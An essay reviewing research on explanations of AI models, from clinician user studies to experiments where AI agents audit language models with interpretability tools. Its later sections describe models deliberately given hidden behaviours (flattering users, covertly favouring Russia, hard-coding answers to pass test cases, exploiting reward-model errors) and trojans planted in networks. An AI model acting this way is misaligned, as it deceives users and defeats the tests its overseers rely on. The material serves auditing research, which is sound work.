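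The experiment was large for its kind and preregistered. But it was a single online session rather than clinical work, and several of the results on wrong advice are only just statistically significant.

Forms of explanation other than text can also make people accept bad advice. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. A model's recommendations did not make their choices more accurate, and explanations led them to agree with the model when it was wrong. Nicolson also reviews a study by Bussone and colleagues in which simple explanations made people doubt a diagnostic system and ignore its advice, while more complex ones made them rely on it too much.

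### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Participants in the X-ray study ranked saliency maps below no explanation at all. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the classifier was the same. Yet they were better at rejecting wrong advice with the maps than with the text they preferred. Similarly, in the test with the black border, the most accurate group rated its explanations the least clear.

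Nicolson reviews two other studies in which people's opinions poorly predicted their behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI system and found that ratings of trust and preference did not predict which explanations would improve joint decisions. In a study by Panigutti and colleagues, clinicians considered the explanations poor but followed the system's advice more often when it came with an explanation.

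He doesn't conclude that researchers should stop asking people's opinions. A questionnaire about trust measures an attitude, which may determine whether doctors are willing to use a system at all. It is a mistake, though, to treat the questionnaire as a measure of reliance, which is a behaviour, or of accuracy.

### Ten clinicians and one kind of explanation

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. The explanations were prototypes, which are parts of earlier images that the model scored as similar, with heat maps marking the matching regions.

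Each participant judged 65 images three times, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and the explanation. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The first improvement was large, but the second was not statistically significant and could also have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Sonographers normally measure the foetus and have no training in judging its age by eye, which helps explain why they did worse than the model.

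The explanations affected participants very differently. Between the second and third rounds, changes in participants' average error ranged from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Nicolson and colleagues judged whether people relied on the model appropriately by comparing its estimate with each person's own first estimate. Reliance was appropriate if the person moved towards the model when the model was closer to the truth, or did not move towards it when the model was no closer. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a sonographer first estimates 190 and the model estimates 204. She should move towards the model. If she overshoots to 215, her error grows from 10 days to 15, but her reliance still counts as appropriate because 215 is closer to 204 than 190 was. This definition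 measures whether following the model was justified, and the researchers report accuracy separately.

By this definition, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases with the estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, not a significant difference. Trust didn't change significantly either. But participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, and by the end of the study they were less comfortable with using such a model in their clinics.

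One participant complained that the heat maps marked a part of the skull with too much interference for anyone to analyse by eye, though perhaps the algorithm could. The researchers suspect that such mismatches with clinicians' own methods lowered some participants' trust. Making the explanations look more familiar might restore that trust, but it would also make them less faithful if the model really uses that part of the image.

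Unlike in the studies above, people's opinions agreed with their results. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, while the others tended to get worse (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error). This may be because they had just used a single kind of explanation on 65 images and were asked whether it had helped, which is easier to judge than which of several models is best. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with only ten people, the study could have detected only very strong predictors.

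In interviews for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why a model had flagged a patient as high risk, but most did not want an explanation every time. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, clinically relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones had no effect or lowered it.

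### Developers, clinicians and people affected by a decision

Developers often look for faults that nobody has described yet. They can tolerate an explanation that is wrong half the time, because they can check each suspected fault by running the model. Heat maps have helped them find such faults. Nicolson describes how Zech and colleagues used saliency maps to discover that a pneumonia model relied on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients during X-rays. Both the tokens and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals.

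Concept scores can also help developers, especially if they can keep asking new questions. Nicolson's TextCAVs method makes a concept vector from a word or phrase, so the user doesn't have to collect example pictures. He entered it in a competition to find trojans, which are hidden faults planted in a network so that a particular pattern triggers a wrong answer. When 100 online workers saw a fixed set of its explanations, the method came third. When a user could query the network repeatedly, the user found all four of the competition's secret trojans. Nicolson calls for properly designed user studies to confirm that interactivity helps, since the two tests also differed in other ways.

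A clinician has less time and usually can't test the model. The most important measurement for her is probably how often she accepts wrong advice, and text alone did badly on that measure. Her expertise also matters. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped doctors who don't specialize in reading X-rays but made no significant difference to specialists, who may already see what the map marks.

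Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what would change it. The participants in these experiments had nothing like that at stake, so we can infer little about her from their results. Text seems the natural choice for her, though it might lead her to accept a refusal she should have challenged if it also makes her readier to agree. Mayne and colleagues found that language models are poor at identifying the smallest change that would alter their own answers. A suitable experiment would give applicants different forms of explanation and measure how often they correctly identified an unfair refusal or found a change that reversed it.

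The same form of explanation can help people with one task and not another. Wang and Yin, whose work Nicolson also reviews, found that SHAP attributions helped people rely on a model appropriately when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. None of the explanations helped when people predicted the type of forest on a piece of land. People probably have some idea of why a criminal record might matter, but few know how soil and slope affect which trees grow on a hillside.

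None of these experiments compared an importance curve with the other forms. The study of FINCH tested people only on FINCH's curves and interaction displays, so it can't show whether a heat map or a paragraph would have helped them more. Most of the comparisons above used photographs or scans, for which curves are a poor choice.

### Usefulness for a named user and task

Nicolson, who also led the study of concept activation vectors described earlier, argues that researchers should stop looking for a general measure of how good an explanation is. He thinks such a measure may be impossible because what counts as a good explanation depends on the person, the method and the purpose. In his view, researchers should instead name the user and the task, and measure whether the explanation improves the result.

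He argues that the desirable properties of an explanation can conflict, such as being short and accounting for as much of the model's output as possible. In his ultrasound model, he wanted users to see only four prototypes at a time. Removing the less important prototypes from the model made those four account for more of each prediction, but it also made the model less accurate. How much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation depends on who will read the explanation and why, so no general score can settle the question.

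Automatic measures also can't predict how people will react. A score for faithfulness or length would have been the same for all ten participants in the ultrasound study, even though the explanations helped some and hindered others.

If explanations are judged by their usefulness, they also have to be compared with other ways of helping the user. Nicolson cites experiments in which showing how certain a model was, or telling people after each case whether they had been right, helped more than explaining the model. He therefore rejects the common claim that medicine can't use models without explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

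Earlier work also held that explanations need a named audience. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretability is poorly specified without a particular audience and problem, and relevancy was already one of Murdoch and colleagues' three standards. But Murdoch and colleagues kept descriptive accuracy as a separate standard, with good reason, since a false explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of misleading highlights would pass a test of usefulness even though its explanations are false. Those highlights might be acceptable to a user who only wants to know when to trust the model, but they would badly mislead a developer who used them to repair it. Nicolson also argues in his thesis that people must understand a method's limitations before using it, so he could accept keeping accuracy separate.

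The main drawback of his approach is that results may not transfer. The X-ray experiment used one text generator, one kind of heat map, a model that was right 70% of the time, and readers who were mostly not specialists. A hospital that changes any of these can't be sure that text will still raise acceptance of wrong advice by a similar amount. Testing five forms with three kinds of user on ten tasks would take 150 experiments, even with one algorithm per form, and the X-ray experiment required 6,800 judgements from people with medical training.

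Some findings may generalize better than others. Explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice about both antidepressants and X-rays, although the tasks and explanations differed. A hospital with a new system therefore has good reason to test for this problem first, using cases in which it knows the model is wrong. It has much less reason to assume that the form of explanation that worked best on chest X-rays will work best for its own patients.

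## Which forms have helped AI agents in experiments?

Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heat maps and asked whether a network relied more on a picture or on the caption written across it. Their answers were close to chance. *Visual-TCAV* describes a similar test in which GPT-5 reads the explanations. It adds a score for each concept, a form of explanation that Kim and colleagues' participants did not see.

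The method starts from concept activation vectors. For a single photograph, it draws a heat map of where the network detected a concept and calculates how much that concept contributed to the class score. The researchers trained one network on plain photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and another on photographs that each had a small lettered tag, such as a "T" for taxis. Tests on photographs with the wrong tags showed that, for cucumbers and taxis, the first network relied on the object and the second on the tag.

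GPT-5 saw 60 photographs of cucumbers and taxis, with explanations of what each network had relied on. For each explanation, it had to say whether the object or the tag seemed to matter more. It could also answer that it couldn't tell, but that counted as a mistake.

| Explanation | Right | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8% | 0% |

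The comparison favoured Visual-TCAV, which gave GPT-5 separate maps for the object and the tag, contribution scores, and example pictures of each concept, while the other methods gave it only a single heat map. GPT-5 could therefore have got nearly everything right by comparing the two scores, without looking at the maps. Leaving out the cases where GPT-5 couldn't tell also makes Grad-CAM look better, since GPT-5 was right in about 84% of the rest.

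### Why use a language model as the reader?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and people can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that this is a particular problem for auditing games, in which teams search a model for a flaw that someone has planted. Their experiment used an AI agent, a language model that can run tools and decide what to do next. They ran it 16 times on each of 56 models in each of 13 setups (chat alone and each of 12 tools), for a total of 11,648 investigations.

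It is much less certain whether the results apply to people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared 14 image-reading models with the human participants in five studies of explanations and found that how well they agreed depended on the model and the task. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that such simulations must fail in situations too different from the training data. A new kind of explanation could be one of those situations.

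A language model also doesn't get bored by a list of 80 interactions or hurry because a patient is waiting. The ten clinicians in the ultrasound study reacted to the same explanations in opposite ways, and 16 runs of one model are unlikely to reproduce that variety.

Model readers can also predict a classifier poorly because they are too good at its task. On one set of film reviews, those tested by Poché and colleagues gave the correct answer nearly every time, whatever explanations they received, and so failed to predict the classifier's mistakes. Explicitly telling a reader to simulate the classifier generally made it do worse. *ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, treats model readers as a cheap approximation of human readers that can show which studies with people are worth paying for.

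These objections matter less if the agent is the intended user. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, to audit new models before release. Agents now do some of this auditing, and a tool's value to them depends on whether it helps them find problems.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The behaviours included flattering every user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appeared in four versions of the model. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described it.

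| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

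Text completion gives the model unfinished text, without the usual chat format, and lets the model continue it. The helper model writes many different openings, and the agent receives all the results. This gives the agent far more examples of what the model writes, but no explanation of them. It doesn't require access to the model's activations.

The tools that read or change activations did less well. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall. The results depended on how the researchers trained the models. The five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of 14 models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in two other groups.

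An SAE could still make a large difference in a particular case. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper.

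The test may underestimate both SAEs and oracles. Their output came from activations on 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to the reply it found suspicious. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations may be hard to detect in those activations.

### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

While developing the tools, the researchers tested each one separately, checking whether its output was informative about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Recognising a relevant clue is much easier for a tester who already knows the planted behaviour than for an agent that has to pick the clue out from hundreds of irrelevant ones.

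Agents often made poor use of the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When an agent could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it was given conversations from another auditing agent, it questioned the model only about a third as often and asked many of those questions about ideas from the conversations, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

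A good clue may not lead an agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agent had a directly relevant clue, an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for the cheating.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, a tool's score alone is weak evidence that it will help, much as people's ratings of an explanation were weak evidence that it improved their decisions.

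### Finding the motive behind odd habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a harder auditing problem. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, share mistaken preferences for these habits, and it behaved accordingly. The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered the target had learned that its habits exploited these errors.

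Agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and SAEs didn't reliably help. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the activations behind the reply. Some of these descriptions labelled the habit of adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

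This is a large improvement over the alternatives, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit to the motive and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, it did well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

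The success is also weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. Some of the descriptions may have come from those weights instead of the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, since the information was correct, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the activation encoded. Anthropic calls the test a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

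### Predicting whether an edit matters

Both audits used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* instead looks for strange behaviour in models' ordinary replies. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

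In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing this calculation:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

For the inputs max = 10 and min = 2, the results range from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the original names instead of the arithmetic.

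The team turns each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the team discards claims where the change fell in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each edit was worth testing.

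A second language model, the predictor, reads the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It may also consult one tool up to five times. This is a test of counterfactual simulatability, and the control is a predictor that sees only the conversation. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

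| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool produced any uplift, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The team also found no uplift for Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning. The team varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call returned, and had Claude Fable 5 adjust prompts and settings overnight, but nothing helped. The team includes inventors of both activation oracles and NLAs, so they probably did not use the tools carelessly or want them to fail.

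### Descriptions without causes

To find out why the tools didn't help, the team examined the NLA's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour. But the predictor had read a description that explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only three of the claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the conversations raised this to 1.2%.

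Weaker hints were common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these hints to the predictions from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the predictor already had.

The NLA's descriptions did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

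In another case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor that read them wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor without the NLA did better because it noticed where the name appeared in the prompt.

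With the NLA, Opus 4.8 was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. A reader who doesn't find a cause in the descriptions may wrongly conclude that there is none.

### Training a model to predict itself

The same team used CHIVE's claims to train models. After each of its own replies, a model had to answer yes or no to a claim about whether an edit would change its behaviour. Both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved substantially on new claims and came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from reading the same conversations.

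The training also helped with hints, although it had not targeted them. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing a user's opinion from the prompt would change its verdict. Afterwards, it detected 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with 9% false alarms. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, it detected 83% of the hints that mattered, but with 53% false alarms. This is still broader transfer than Hase and Potts found.

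The improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's private knowledge of itself. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training, and Qwen did equally well at predicting Llama's. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. That advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after more training when the behaviours are this varied.

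Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Before training, the models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five readers. After training, the explanations helped the weakest readers. They misled the strongest, because they confidently described edits that often did not matter. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations help readers, but their models made decisions about short lists of facts. Such decisions are probably easier to explain than strange replies to open-ended requests.

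Written reasoning could mislead too. Asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 for a story, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and reasoned that it had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

### Why did the tools help in the audits?

The most convincing explanation for the conflict is that planted behaviours leave unusual traces. A request for a recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so a description that mentions them stands out. *Would this change your answer?* describes a similar way to find a word that a model was trained to keep secret, by looking for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The predictor can already see the names "max" and "min" there, so a description that mentions them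 doesn't help it work out whether they caused the mistake.

The mixed results in AuditBench fit this explanation, since activation tools helped with behaviours planted in some ways but not in others. But none of these experiments used the same agent and tools on both planted and natural behaviours, so the explanation remains untested.

The agents in the audits could also follow up a clue by questioning the model, as one did with AI regulation, while CHIVE's predictor could only read. Letting it edit the prompt or the activations would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. A vague clue is much more useful to an agent that can check it, which probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain why NLAs made Gemini's predictions worse.

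A third possibility is that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at deciding between them. CHIVE supplies the hypothesis, so it doesn't measure whether a tool helps to find one. The team doubts that this omits much of the tools' value. They took four published cases in which NLAs had suggested the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

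There were only four cases, and whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Guessing the cause of a known behaviour is also easier than noticing that a model has a hidden motive. An NLA may therefore be most useful for scanning many conversations for something nobody expected. CHIVE's results suggest that an engineer who already has a strange reply and a few possible causes should edit the prompt and rerun the model, which costs far less than training an NLA.
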